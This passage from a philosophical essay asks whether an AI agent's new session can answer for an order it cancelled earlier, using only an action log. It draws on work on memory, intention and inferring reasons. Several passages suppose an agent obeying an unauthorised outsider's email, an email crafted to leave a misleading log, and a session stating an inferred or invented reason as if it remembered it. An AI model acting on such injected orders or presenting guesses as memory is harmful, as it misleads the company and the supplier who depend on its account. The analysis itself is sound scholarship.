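Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, compares two people who face the same accusation and remember nothing. One lost his memory through no fault of his own, which may reduce his responsibility or show that he is unfit to stand trial. The other took a forgetting pill before he committed the wrong, and his responsibility is undiminished. People have some control over forgetting even without a pill. In one experiment Bernecker cites, participants told to forget recalled about 24% fewer personal events from the previous week than those told to remember. A company has far more control over its software's memory. If it switched off storage before giving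 its agent a questionable task, it would be in the same position as the man who took the pill.

Most forgetting is less deliberate, and Bernecker examines several explanations of why we might blame someone for it. On the tracing account, the blame comes from an earlier moment when the person knew what she was doing, had control over it and chose badly. For example, a man who has often forgotten his partner's birthday knows that he needs a reminder. If he doesn't set one and forgets again, he is more to blame than a man who forgets for the first time.

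The tracing account works only if the person had grounds to distrust her memory. Bernecker discusses Jill, who leaves her sleeping baby in a hot car while she collects her son from school. A dispute with the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the baby. We can blame her for relying on unaided memory when so much was at stake. But if her memory for important things had never failed before, Bernecker thinks the tracing account can't explain why she would also be to blame for forgetting the baby.

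Tracing works better for AI agents than for Jill. She had some reason to trust her memory, but someone who knows that a session leaves only an action log cannot expect the agent's reasons to be preserved. So we can ask who knew this on Monday and could have done something about it.

On the tracing account, the agent itself is at fault only if it knew that only the log would survive the session and had somewhere to write down its reasons. Otherwise, there was no earlier lapse on its part. If its instructions included that warning and gave it a file for notes, failing to write "cancelled because of late deliveries" would resemble failing to set the birthday reminder.

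An agent that did not design its memory will often be in that position, and the fault then usually lies with the company that deployed it, which decided how long to keep transcripts and whether to ask for notes. The stakes matter too, because Bernecker argues that people must take more care to remember when forgetting would do more harm. An agent has more reason to record why it cancelled a large order, which a small supplier may depend on, than why it cancelled a box of paper clips.

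The model's developer sometimes shares the fault. If the developer did not make clear that changing models could lose the earlier reasoning without an error message, a company that loses it this way has some claim to be like Jill. The company can make that claim only for the first loss, and after that it is more like the man who keeps forgetting birthdays.

Bernecker also considers the view that people are to blame for forgetting what a rational person in their situation would have remembered. He rejects it because nobody can say precisely how much a rational person would remember. In an office, a written rule can remove much of this vagueness. The purchasing company's procedure requires two checks before a cancellation and does not mention recording the reason. The agent followed the procedure, so any complaint that the reason wasn't recorded should go to whoever wrote it.

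Other philosophers, called attributionists, hold that forgetting is blameworthy when it expresses what a person cares about. Bernecker objects that a devoted dog owner may once forget her dog in a hot car, and it would be ad hoc to accuse her of secret indifference just to blame her. The objection is even stronger for the purchasing agent, whose reasons would have vanished at the end of the session however much weight it gave to the supplier's interests. Attributionists could more easily criticise an agent that filled its notes file with price comparisons but didn't record why it dropped a supplier.

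Whoever is at fault for losing the reason may have done nothing wrong in cancelling the order. The company can explain why it kept no reasons, because its own staff made that choice, but the supplier won't learn from this why it lost the order. If the company could easily have kept the reason, it seems fair to resolve the doubt against the company, for example by having it compensate the supplier when the supplier's claim depends on a reason that nobody can now recover.

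## The view that reasons must be known from within

Suppose the agent had also recorded its reason on Monday: "Cancelled because deliveries were late." On Tuesday the supplier asks why it lost the order, and the new session reads out that line. The answer is true, but a receptionist could have read out the same line, and nobody would say that the receptionist had answered for the cancellation. On the strictest of the four views, the new session has done no more than the receptionist, because an agent can answer for an action only if it knows its reasons as the one who acted on them. Someone who reads a record can know only what any other reader could.

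### Knowledge without observation

The view draws on Anscombe (1957), who argued in *Intention* that people know their intentional actions without observation. A woman opening a window can say what she is doing without looking, and can usually say why without studying her own behaviour for clues, whereas a neighbour would have to guess both from watching her.

Anscombe's explanation is that the agent's knowledge helps to make the action what it is. She borrowed Thomas Aquinas's formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas an observer's knowledge comes from the thing observed. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead 2009) gives the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board. She knows what she is going to write before she writes it, so she can't have learned it from the feeling of her hand moving.

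Anscombe also imagined a man who goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book, explains that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper corrects what is in the basket. An action log is like the detective's list. If it recorded a cancellation when the agent had only postponed the order, the log would need correcting.

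The line about late deliveries is less like the detective's list. If the agent had written it as a plan before acting, it would have guided the agent on Monday, as the shopper's list guides the shopping. By Tuesday the action is over, so the new session can use the line only as evidence of what the agent meant to do, like a detective who finds the shopper's list afterwards.

Özaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (2016) puts more weight on another of Anscombe's examples, a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see. He gives orders but receives no reports. He would need a superhuman imagination to know what stage the work had reached, but Anscombe counts his knowledge of what is done as practical knowledge. Özaltun reads him, rather than the workmen, as the agent because he decides what to do at each step. AI agents resemble him in that they act by sending commands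 to tools. Tuesday's session is more like someone who is given the record of his orders after the building is finished.

Real directors get reports, and Zhihan Li describes a challenge to Anscombe on this point. Anscombe said that a person can write with her eyes shut, and that sight only helps her write more neatly. Critics reply that she would still need to feel the pen against the paper. They may be right, but this does little to show that someone could learn her reasons from a log. The writer can learn from the feel of the pen whether the ink is reaching the page, but not why she is writing a letter.

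### Deciding and discovering

Richard Moran developed a related idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book mainly about how people know their own beliefs and other attitudes. If you ask someone whether she thinks there will be another world war, she normally decides by thinking about the state of the world, not by examining her own mind. Moran called this the deliberative stance. If she instead worked out her opinion from things she had said in the past, as a friend might, she would be taking the theoretical stance towards herself.

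Moran described a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from the evidence and her analyst's interpretations, that she feels betrayed by someone close to her. Yet when she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she may find she doesn't think so. Her belief that she feels betrayed may be true and well supported, but she knows about the feeling from evidence, as her analyst does, and can't give reasons for feeling that way.

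On the strict view, neither stance lets Tuesday's session provide what the supplier asked for. The session can read the record and discover that the agent acted because of late deliveries, but that is the theoretical stance. It can also deliberate about whether late deliveries are a good reason to cancel an order, but that produces only the session's opinion on Tuesday, which may have nothing to do with why the agent cancelled the order.

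Moran's contrast is therefore most useful for attitudes that a person still has. People can't find the motivating reason for a past action by fresh deliberation either, so any advantage they have over the new session must come from memory.

### The fan, the spectator and the reader of a log

O'Brien's *Practical Understanding* describes a special relationship that an agent has to her action while acting, and that an observer lacks. She has it simply because she is the agent, and it begins when the action does. It normally gives her an authority about what she is doing and why that nobody else has. Philosophers usually call this relationship knowledge. O'Brien argues that it must include understanding, a grasp of how the parts of something fit together, which comes in degrees.

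A child can know something without understanding it. In O'Brien's example, a parent tells a child that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child knows why the house caught fire, but can't tell whether the colour of the wires or the two As in the street's name mattered. He also can't say, except by luck, what would have happened if things had been different.

O'Brien makes the same point with an example of two people watching a basketball player take a free throw. A keen fan knows that the throw follows from an earlier foul, and that the player is choosing her stance to improve her chances. Someone has told a naive spectator, who has never seen the game, that the player is taking a free throw and that this should help her team. He still doesn't know whether kissing a small crucifix is part of the procedure, or whether she wants the ball to bounce off the rim.

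Like the game, an intentional action has a structure, which comes from the agent's plan and the standards she is trying to meet. O'Brien thinks our questions about actions assume that the agent grasps this structure. If you ask a woman why she is picking up her car keys, she may say that she is driving to the shop. If you then ask why she doesn't walk, she may explain that she has hurt her foot, and if you ask whether she could do without the milk, she may say she needs it for breakfast. She couldn't answer all these questions if she knew only that she was driving to the shop.

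In O'Brien's last case, an agent loses the structure halfway through. Anna crosses the kitchen and starts to open the fridge, then realises that she can't remember what she wanted. She can still say, truly and with authority, that she is opening the fridge door. But she has been meaning to check a faulty seal, and if that was her plan, she should pull slowly and watch the seal. If she only wanted milk, she needn't. O'Brien concludes that knowing what one is doing isn't enough for the special relationship, since Anna knows what she is doing but has at best a borderline case of that relationship.

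A session with the line about late deliveries is in much the same position as the child. It has one true statement of the cause, which it accepts on someone else's word. If the supplier asks whether one late delivery would have been enough, or why the agent didn't ask for a discount instead, the session has no basis for an answer. A session with only the five log entries is worse off, because it lacks even that statement.

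The session does better on matters of procedure because it knows how purchasing is done. In this it resembles the fan, who can explain a free throw very well but still isn't answering for it. O'Brien notes that the player's understanding, unlike the fan's, is closely connected to the thinking that guides her throw, including her plans for what to do if she misses.

Anna's closest counterpart is an agent whose earlier context is replaced by a summary mid-task. If this happens just after the purchasing agent opens the contract, and the summary leaves out the purpose of the check, the agent can say that it has the contract open, but it doesn't know whether to look for a penalty clause or a price. In Tuesday's session, by contrast, the agent has no unfinished cancellation to carry out, so it may not notice that the plan is missing until the supplier asks about it.

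### After the action is over

The player, the woman with the car keys and the director of the building are all in the middle of acting, but people usually have to answer for their actions afterwards, often long afterwards. If knowledge from within ends when the action does, the strict view implies that no one has ever answered for a past action, which is far too strong a conclusion.

Michael Thompson seems to accept the restriction in a 2011 essay on Anscombe, where he writes that "there is practical knowledge only when the thing is precisely NOT done". In *Knowing What I Have Done*, Haase (2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind this. I cannot be crossing a street and already be on the other side. So if practical knowledge is always knowledge of what I am doing now, it can never include the fact that I have crossed.

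Haase thinks the restriction is a mistake, and he uses Oedipus to show that a person can know his own deeds in two ways. Oedipus learned through testimony and inference that he had killed his father. But he had always known that he had killed a man on the road, and nothing in the play suggests that he needed evidence for that. Haase also argues that knowing what one is doing includes knowledge of the past. To know that I am crossing the street, and not just about to, I must know that I have already gone some of the way.

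Marcus, in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, accepts this argument, although Haase aimed it partly at him. Marcus holds that an intentional action is itself a judgment about what is to be done. Haase objected that such a judgment can't contain knowledge of what one has already done, because nothing about that remains to be decided. Marcus replies that memory can preserve practical knowledge in the same way it preserves perceptual knowledge. If I know that a house is purple because I saw it this morning, memory preserves the seeing along with the colour, so my knowledge still rests on perception. Similarly, on his view, I once represented an action as to be done, and I now represent it as what was to be done.

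Marcus illustrates this with an example of Haase's. I know that my spatula is in the drawer because I put it there, and I remember doing so. I don't remember somebody putting it there and then work out that this person was me, as I might see someone in a mirror walking mud into a restaurant and then realise that it's me.

Completion raises a further problem, because "I was building a model" doesn't imply "I built it". Marcus suggests that I may learn by observation that I have finished, without all my knowledge of the action becoming an observer's. This is plausible, but it hardly matters for the purchasing agent. The log shows that the agent completed the cancellation, and the supplier wants to know why. The agent already had its reason while it was acting, so memory could preserve that reason even if Marcus were wrong about completion.

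His reply keeps the strict view from being absurd, since it allows people who remember their actions to answer for them. On his account, the log is inadequate because it preserves some of what the agent knew on Monday but not how the agent knew it.

However, the line between acting and remembering is harder to draw for a language model. Even while it was cancelling the order, the agent knew which checks it had made only because the earlier part of the session was in its context. If this counts as knowing from within, the model would still know its reasons from within if a company reopened Monday's conversation on Tuesday with all the reasoning preserved, because it would have the same context. If it doesn't count, the agent never knew its earlier steps from within, and it is hard to see how it could have known its reasons for them from within either. A defender of the strict view could accept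 either conclusion, and experiments on self-knowledge in models may help her choose. In both cases, she would still deny that a model remembers what it did when someone pastes five log entries into a new conversation.

### Following brief notes

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a kind of remembering that uses scraps of evidence. *Remembering intentions* (Child, 2010) begins with his remarks on a speaker who is interrupted and later finishes her sentence. Wittgenstein compared this to following a line of thought from brief notes. The notes might fit several continuations, but the speaker doesn't choose between interpretations of them. She remembers what she was going to say. He also compared the details she recalls to a dark photograph in which only a hand, part of a face and a hat are visible, although she seems to know for certain what the whole picture showed.

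The five log entries are like the visible parts of the photograph. An agent that remembered Monday might need only these entries to recall the whole decision. The new session has the same entries but no memory of Monday, so it has to choose between interpretations of them.

Child defends the view that there are facts about our past attitudes, and argues against reading Wittgenstein as saying that a person's later, sincere statement settles what she had intended. If a sincere statement were enough, the purchasing agent in Tuesday's session could make something its reason for Monday's cancellation just by naming it.

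### An old diary

Ruth finds a diary entry from ten years ago that reads "Wrote to Hartley's and turned the job down." Her daughter asks why she did that. Rereading the entry, Ruth remembers that she was sitting at the kitchen table, her father was ill, and she couldn't face moving away. None of this is in the diary. She can add that she thought of asking the firm to wait, and that she would have gone if her father had been well. If the entry had given the salary as her reason, she could say that this was only what she told people.

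Now suppose reading the diary brings back no memories. Ruth knows from it that she refused the job, and she may guess that her father's illness had something to do with it. She is roughly in a biographer's position, although she has better access to her own tastes and habits. *Memory and the A-Series*, a paper on memory and the passage of time, distinguishes remembering performing an action from merely remembering that one performed it. Ruth has only the second, from reading the diary.

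The strict view handles this pair of cases well. It is less convincing if the entry also says "because of Dad" and reading it still brings back no memory. The strict view implies that Ruth is only passing on testimony when she tells her daughter that she refused the job because of her father. In one sense she is, but the testimony comes from her earlier self, who knew the reason from within when she wrote it down. It would be odd for her daughter to complain that Ruth hadn't answered her at all. The complaint would make more sense if her daughter asked whether Ruth would have gone if Ruth's father had recovered by the summer, and Ruth could only guess.

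The purchasing agent is always like Ruth when her memory doesn't return, because a new session has no memory for the log to bring back. This can be hard to notice, since the session may say "I cancelled the order because the deliveries were late" as fluently as if it remembered. The supplier can better judge whether it remembers by asking for a detail that isn't in the record. Ruth can supply such details when her memory returns, but the session can only infer them or make them up.

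### What a rich record might supply

O'Brien's view may leave room for the log, because she doubts that an agent's special relationship to her action has to exclude observation. In one of her examples, a man presses hard on the top sheet of a stack of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies. He can't be sure that it has worked until he looks. Many philosophers have worried that an agent who relied on looking would lag behind her own action, like someone who wonders "what is this body bringing about?" She would also seem to lose her authority, since an onlooker could see as much as she could. O'Brien replies that the man's understanding guides his looking. He knows that the copies are meant to be handouts, so he knows what to check and what a blank tenth sheet would mean for his plan.

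If understanding is what matters, a rich enough record might supply it, since the basketball fan also had to learn the rules from somewhere. A record of the agent's plan, the alternatives it rejected and how much lateness it would tolerate would let the new session answer the supplier's further questions. The child could not answer further questions about the wiring because he had only one sentence about it.

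O'Brien doesn't go this far. The man with the carbon copies understands his action before he looks, while the new session would have to get its understanding from what it reads. She also argues only that understanding is necessary for the special relationship, which she still thinks only the agent has. The supplier's lawyer could study the same record and understand the cancellation as well as the session did. Anyone who thinks that answering requires an authority no outsider could have will say that the session still isn't answering. That may not matter to a supplier who wants to know why it lost the order and to argue about whether the reason was good enough.

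## The view that reasons can be inferred from the record

When Ruth's diary brings back no memories, she can only work out why she turned the job down as a biographer would. According to the third of the four views, people do this far more often than they realise, inferring their own reasons from their conduct and circumstances as they infer other people's. The view holds that this is not an inferior way to give one's reasons, and that an agent can do the same with a log.

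### Knowing what one used to think

In *Reason and the past*, Lawlor (2005) asks how people can know their past attitudes when they have no memory impressions as evidence. She holds that they infer what they used to think, and that the inference depends on whether they happen to be rational and consistent. She rejects two arguments for the view, held by some philosophers, that a person's rationality is enough to secure this knowledge. She thinks her account also better explains why people sometimes get their past attitudes wrong.

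Suppose a man finds his signature on an old petition against a bypass. He opposes the bypass now and assumes he hasn't changed his mind, so he concludes that he signed because he opposed it. If he signed to please a neighbour, he is wrong, and he can't discover this from his reasoning alone. Tuesday's session can likewise assume that Monday's session weighed late deliveries the same way it does, but that assumption is riskier if the company has changed models since.

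The psychologist Daryl Bem extended the idea to people's current attitudes. According to his "Self-Perception Theory" (1972), people often learn what they think by noticing what they do, as an observer would. They do this only to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", according to a passage that Greenwald (1975) reproduces. A session that has only a log from Monday has no internal cues about Monday's decision, so Bem would expect a person in its position to rely on inference.

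Memory may be a poor alternative. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on high school students' opinions about bussing children to integrate schools. A week or two after filling in a questionnaire, the students discussed the subject in small groups, each with a well-prepared confederate who argued against the others. Most of those who had favoured bussing changed sides. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned them that their answers could be checked against the questionnaires. The students who had originally favoured bussing recalled having been, on average, against it.

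In that experiment, the questionnaire was a better guide to what the students had thought than their own memories were. Harrelson (2016), in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge*, argues from research of this kind that we have no special authority about our own pasts. People change their stories as they retell them and more easily recall episodes that fit their image of themselves, so he thinks we know our pasts much as historians know the past, through public accounts that others can correct. An action log, unlike a memory, stays the same each time someone reads it. But it records only what the agent did, whereas the questionnaire recorded the students' opinions directly.

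### Four identical pairs of stockings

The case for inference is stronger still if people have to infer their reasons even moments after acting. Nisbett and Wilson tested this in what was presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

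Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make them, not by remembering how they made them. To answer, they draw on theories they share with others around them. For example, knit and sheerness are more plausible reasons for preferring a pair of stockings than its place on a table. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be relying on a general belief about why people enjoy parties. The only private information he needs is that the guests weren't people he strongly dislikes.

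If this is right, an observer with the same theories should explain a person's judgments as well as the person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read a woman's application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the application, estimated how such facts would influence their own ratings.

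For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects, and the observers' estimates correlated at 0.98. For ratings of likeability, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. On all four qualities, the two groups' answers correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99. Each figure compares averages for only five facts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the pattern suggests that the participants had no better access to the influences on their ratings than people who had heard only a summary.

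This is the best argument for the third view. If people explain themselves by applying general theories to what they did and their circumstances, then a session that applies its knowledge of purchasing to a log is doing the same thing. The strict view would then require a kind of knowledge that people rarely have.

However, the stockings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. This fits the distinction between motivating and merely explanatory reasons. Suppose a shopper says that she chose the pair on the right because it was sheerer. Its position may explain why it looked sheerer to her, but sheerness could still be her reason for choosing it. She would then have identified her motivating reason correctly, even though the pair was no sheerer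 than the others.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies did not show that people could never report such influences accurately.

### Choosers and observers

A larger set of experiments suggests that people do know something about their choices that observers can't infer. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards, each person reported how much weight she had given to each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained her choices in a computer model.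 In the first study, the average correlation was 0.80. About half the people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average was still 0.75 without them. When people chose between real films instead, the average was 0.57.

Morris and colleagues then showed each chooser's decisions to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had seen every choice and presumably shared the choosers' general beliefs about homes and films, so the choosers must have had some further source of knowledge, which Morris and colleagues think was plausibly introspection. Observers who were demographically similar to a chooser did no better than the rest, which counts against another explanation they considered, that choosers relied on theories about their own tastes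 that observers lacked.

These results count against the claim that people are only observers of themselves. But the choosers had been told to pay attention to how they decided, and had reported on their choices immediately afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes and people forget what was in front of them. Inference may therefore play a larger part in explaining a choice made ten years ago than in explaining one made a minute ago.

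The observers' results are also encouraging for anyone who has to work from a record. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so they learned a good deal about what mattered to a stranger. But they had a hundred choices to learn from, and the experimenters had varied the attributes from one choice to the next, whereas the purchasing agent's log contains a single cancellation.

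### Making sense of an agent

In an influential paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson held that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. To find the reason, an interpreter looks for an attitude and a belief that make the action sensible from the agent's point of view. For example, the purchasing agent may have wanted the company to have a reliable supplier and believed that cancelling this order would help it get one.

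Nearly any action becomes sensible if the interpreter can attribute strange enough beliefs to the agent. In later work, Davidson therefore argued that interpreters must assume an agent is largely consistent and mostly right about its surroundings. Under this principle, which philosophers call the principle of charity, an interpreter should not suppose, without evidence, that the agent cancelled the order because it wanted the company to run out of paper and believed that suppliers deliver more when customers cancel.

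But Davidson also recognised that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason, as with the driver and the children outside the school. His solution was that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused her action. So an interpretation that makes the cancellation sensible gives us a possible reason, but we still need evidence that this reason caused the cancellation.

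### Different aims behind the same conduct

More evidence about conduct would often help, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't settle the matter by itself. They imagined an observer who knows an agent's entire policy, π, which specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

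Armstrong and Mindermann divided the agent into two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the agent values it. The planner, p, turns those scores into conduct, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy is what results when the planner is applied to the reward:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R. For any reward function, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, so the agent would act from habit and want nothing. Another pair that fits π has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so the agent would never have made a mistake.

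A third possibility reverses the agent's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

One purchasing agent wants low prices and is good at getting them. Another wants high prices but always does what serves its own wishes worst. Both place the same orders with the same suppliers, and would do so in any situation an observer could set up.

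The perverse agent is about as simple as the sensible one, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing two signs adds only a few instructions. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor, but here it gives little reason to choose the sensible agent over the perverse one.

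The other two odd interpretations are even simpler. Any pair that fits the agent must contain enough information to produce its policy, which sets a minimum length. A program that specifies the policy and adds "and it wants nothing" is barely longer than that minimum. A realistic account of a person must include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic account more complex than the odd ones, though they present this part as a conjecture.

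An assumption about the agent's aims or the way it reasons would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it chooses better actions more often than worse ones and its mistakes are random. This rules out the perverse agent, but it is too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find weaker assumptions that are still enough. They point out that people regularly agree about what others want, so people must already share some such assumptions.

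Davidson's principle of charity looks like one of them. The result is therefore less damaging to the third view than it may seem, because nobody who reads the purchasing log seriously thinks the agent was trying to pay more. But the result does show that anyone who infers a reason from the log, including the new session, must also rely on assumptions about what such agents want and what mistakes they make.

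Interpreting the agent's conduct charitably can also mislead. Cancelling because of late deliveries or a lower price would be sensible, but obeying an email from someone with no authority would be a blunder. A session that assumes the agent acted sensibly on Monday will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that an outsider manipulated it, which is the explanation the company most needs to know about.

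Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which interpreting a player charitably, as rational, does not reveal her aims. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and think she is probably ahead because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his hand is better because he is betting confidently. These aims are exactly opposed, but calling is rational in both cases.

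Observing Alice in other circumstances would help, for example in a hand where she already knew Bob's cards. Replaying an agent's decision with one consideration changed can provide similar evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could also look at the procedure Alice followed, since one version of her calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This would work only if we could tell what the steps stood for.

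### Probabilities for the cancelled order

Inferring the agent's reason from the purchasing log is easier than Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because we can assume that the agent was trying to do its job and ask which of three reasons it acted on. For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of them was the reason. Suppose also that, before looking at the log, we give late deliveries a probability of 50%, the lower price 30% and the email 20%.

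To revise these figures by Bayes' rule, we multiply each one by the probability that the agent would have left this record if it had acted for that reason, and then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. The five entries fit all three reasons equally well, so they give us no evidence for one reason over another. We multiply all three figures by the same number, and scaling returns them to 50, 30 and 20%.

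Now suppose the company checks a separate log of the web pages its agents visit and finds that the agent opened the rival's price list just before cancelling. An agent attracted by a lower price would probably do this, so we give opening the list a probability of 80% in that case. An agent acting on late deliveries or on the email would have less reason to look, so we give it 10% in each of those cases.

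| Reason | Probability before | Probability of opening the price list for this reason | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 16% |
| Lower price | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 77% |
| Email | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.31. Dividing each of them by that total gives the last column, which adds up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding. One entry makes the lower price by far the most likely reason. If the web log were complete and showed no such visit, that would also be evidence, and the same method would give about 65% for late deliveries, 9% for the lower price and 26% for the email.

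The new entry is useful because the agent didn't have to open the price list. If company procedure required checking rivals' prices before every cancellation, the entry would be equally likely in all three cases, as the first five entries are. Someone inferring an agent's reasons should therefore pay most attention to what it did without being required to.

The result also depends on the figures we started with. If nearly all of the company's past cancellations had been for lateness, we might have begun with 80% for late deliveries and 10% for each of the others. After the same visit, late deliveries and the lower price would then be at 47% each. A company can base its starting figures on earlier cancellations whose reasons it knows, but if it has never recorded any reasons, it can only guess.

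Estimating how probable the visit was in each case also takes some knowledge of the world. Suppose the unauthorised email came from someone working for the rival and included a link to its price list. An agent that obeyed the email might then be as likely to open the list as one looking for a bargain. If we raise the probability that an agent obeying the email would open the list from 10% to 80%, the probability that the agent was obeying the email, given the visit, rises from 6% to 36%. An outsider who knew how the company read its logs could write the email so that the agent left a misleading record.

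### What the session can tell the supplier

With the original figures, the new session can tell the supplier that the agent probably cancelled because a rival was cheaper. It should say "probably" and explain that it is relying on the visit to the price list. If it says only "I cancelled because a rival was cheaper", it has a nearly one in four chance of being wrong, and the supplier can't tell that it is guessing.

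People make similar inferences about themselves, and their wording sometimes shows it. Someone who finds an angry message that she doesn't remember writing may say, "I must have been tired." But people don't always notice when they are inferring. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel most certain of an explanation when there are few possible causes and one is conspicuous and plausible. The price list would be such a cause even if the agent had acted on the email.

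The less likely explanations still matter to the people who act on the answer. A 6% chance that an outsider gave the agent its orders is enough to justify checking the inbox. The supplier may also want to know that late deliveries are still a possible explanation, because it could then produce its delivery records or offer to improve.

An agent can lose track of the uncertainty in an inferred reason if it saves the reason for later sessions. A note that reads "order cancelled because rival was cheaper" looks the same whether the agent wrote it on Monday as it acted or on Tuesday after studying the log. When the agent reads the note on Wednesday, it will assume it wrote the note as it acted, unless the note includes its date, the evidence and the probability that the inference is correct.

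## The view that answering means justifying or disowning the act now

The probabilities for the cancelled order all concern what moved the agent on Monday. On the fourth view, the new session can answer the supplier without knowing that. It looks at what it did and decides now whether the cancellation was right. By answering, it commits itself to either defending the cancellation or disowning it.

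People often answer in this way for organisations. Suppose parents ask a new head teacher why the school expelled their son last year. She wasn't there, but she can read the file and either defend the decision or say the school was wrong and take the boy back. The parents get an answer from someone able to act on it, even though she can't tell them what her predecessor was thinking.

### Settling a question and standing by a claim

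The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2010) contrasts asking someone why she has a headache with asking why she believes something. We expect her to say what caused the headache, but to defend the belief. Hieronymi explains the difference by treating a belief as a person's own answer to a question. Someone who believes that the butler is guilty has settled whether he did it, so we can ask her for the considerations that settled it. An intention similarly settles the question of what to do.

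If this person forgets the evidence that first convinced her, she can look at the evidence again and give the reasons she finds convincing now. That is a proper answer, because she still has the belief and it now rests on those reasons. On the fourth view, much the same is true of the cancellation.

But cancelling an order, unlike holding a belief, is over once it is done. The agent settled whether to cancel on Monday, so on Tuesday it can settle only whether cancelling was right. Hieronymi also defines answerability in terms of the reasons for which a person acted, so her account supports the fourth view only where the agent still has something to settle. Here the agent can still settle whether to leave the order cancelled, because the company could still reinstate it. If the agent leaves it cancelled on Tuesday, it does so for the reasons it has then.

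Robert Brandom's philosophy of language fits the view better, because he treats giving reasons as a public act. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, summarises Brandom as holding that people who talk to one another keep a kind of score of what each has committed herself to and is entitled to claim. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays. The speaker owes the friend a true statement and good grounds for making it.

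When the session says that late deliveries justified the cancellation, it takes on several commitments of this kind, none of which depend on what the agent was thinking on Monday. It has to produce the delivery history if the supplier disputes the claim, withdraw the claim if the dates turn out to be wrong, and treat other suppliers who are just as late the same way or explain the difference.

### The lorry driver

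In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver has to answer to the child's family, because a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver could now endorse or correct.

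Kiener's argument builds on Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she has reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take her children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the accident, but he would wrong the family again if he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The next best thing therefore includes acknowledging his part in it and explaining the care he took. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases but doesn't claim to have proved it.

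He adds in a note that the driver would owe the family an answer even if they already knew exactly what had happened and that the driver had taken due care. This helps the fourth view, because an answer that gives the family no new facts must have some purpose other than informing them. The answer can also be very short. The driver might just say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

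The purchasing agent's log seems to be enough for this kind of answer. The fourth entry shows that the agent caused the supplier's loss, and the second and third are some evidence that it took care. If the agent's role required it to guard against groundless cancellations, the supplier could demand an answer without first finding out which reason the agent acted on.

However, the example of the driver makes motives look less important than they are. The driver had no motive for hitting the child, because he didn't mean to, but the purchasing agent did mean to cancel the order. Kiener himself says that answering involves explaining one's motivation and the good one saw in what one did, and he contrasts this with an eyewitness's detached report.

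### What the session can say from the log

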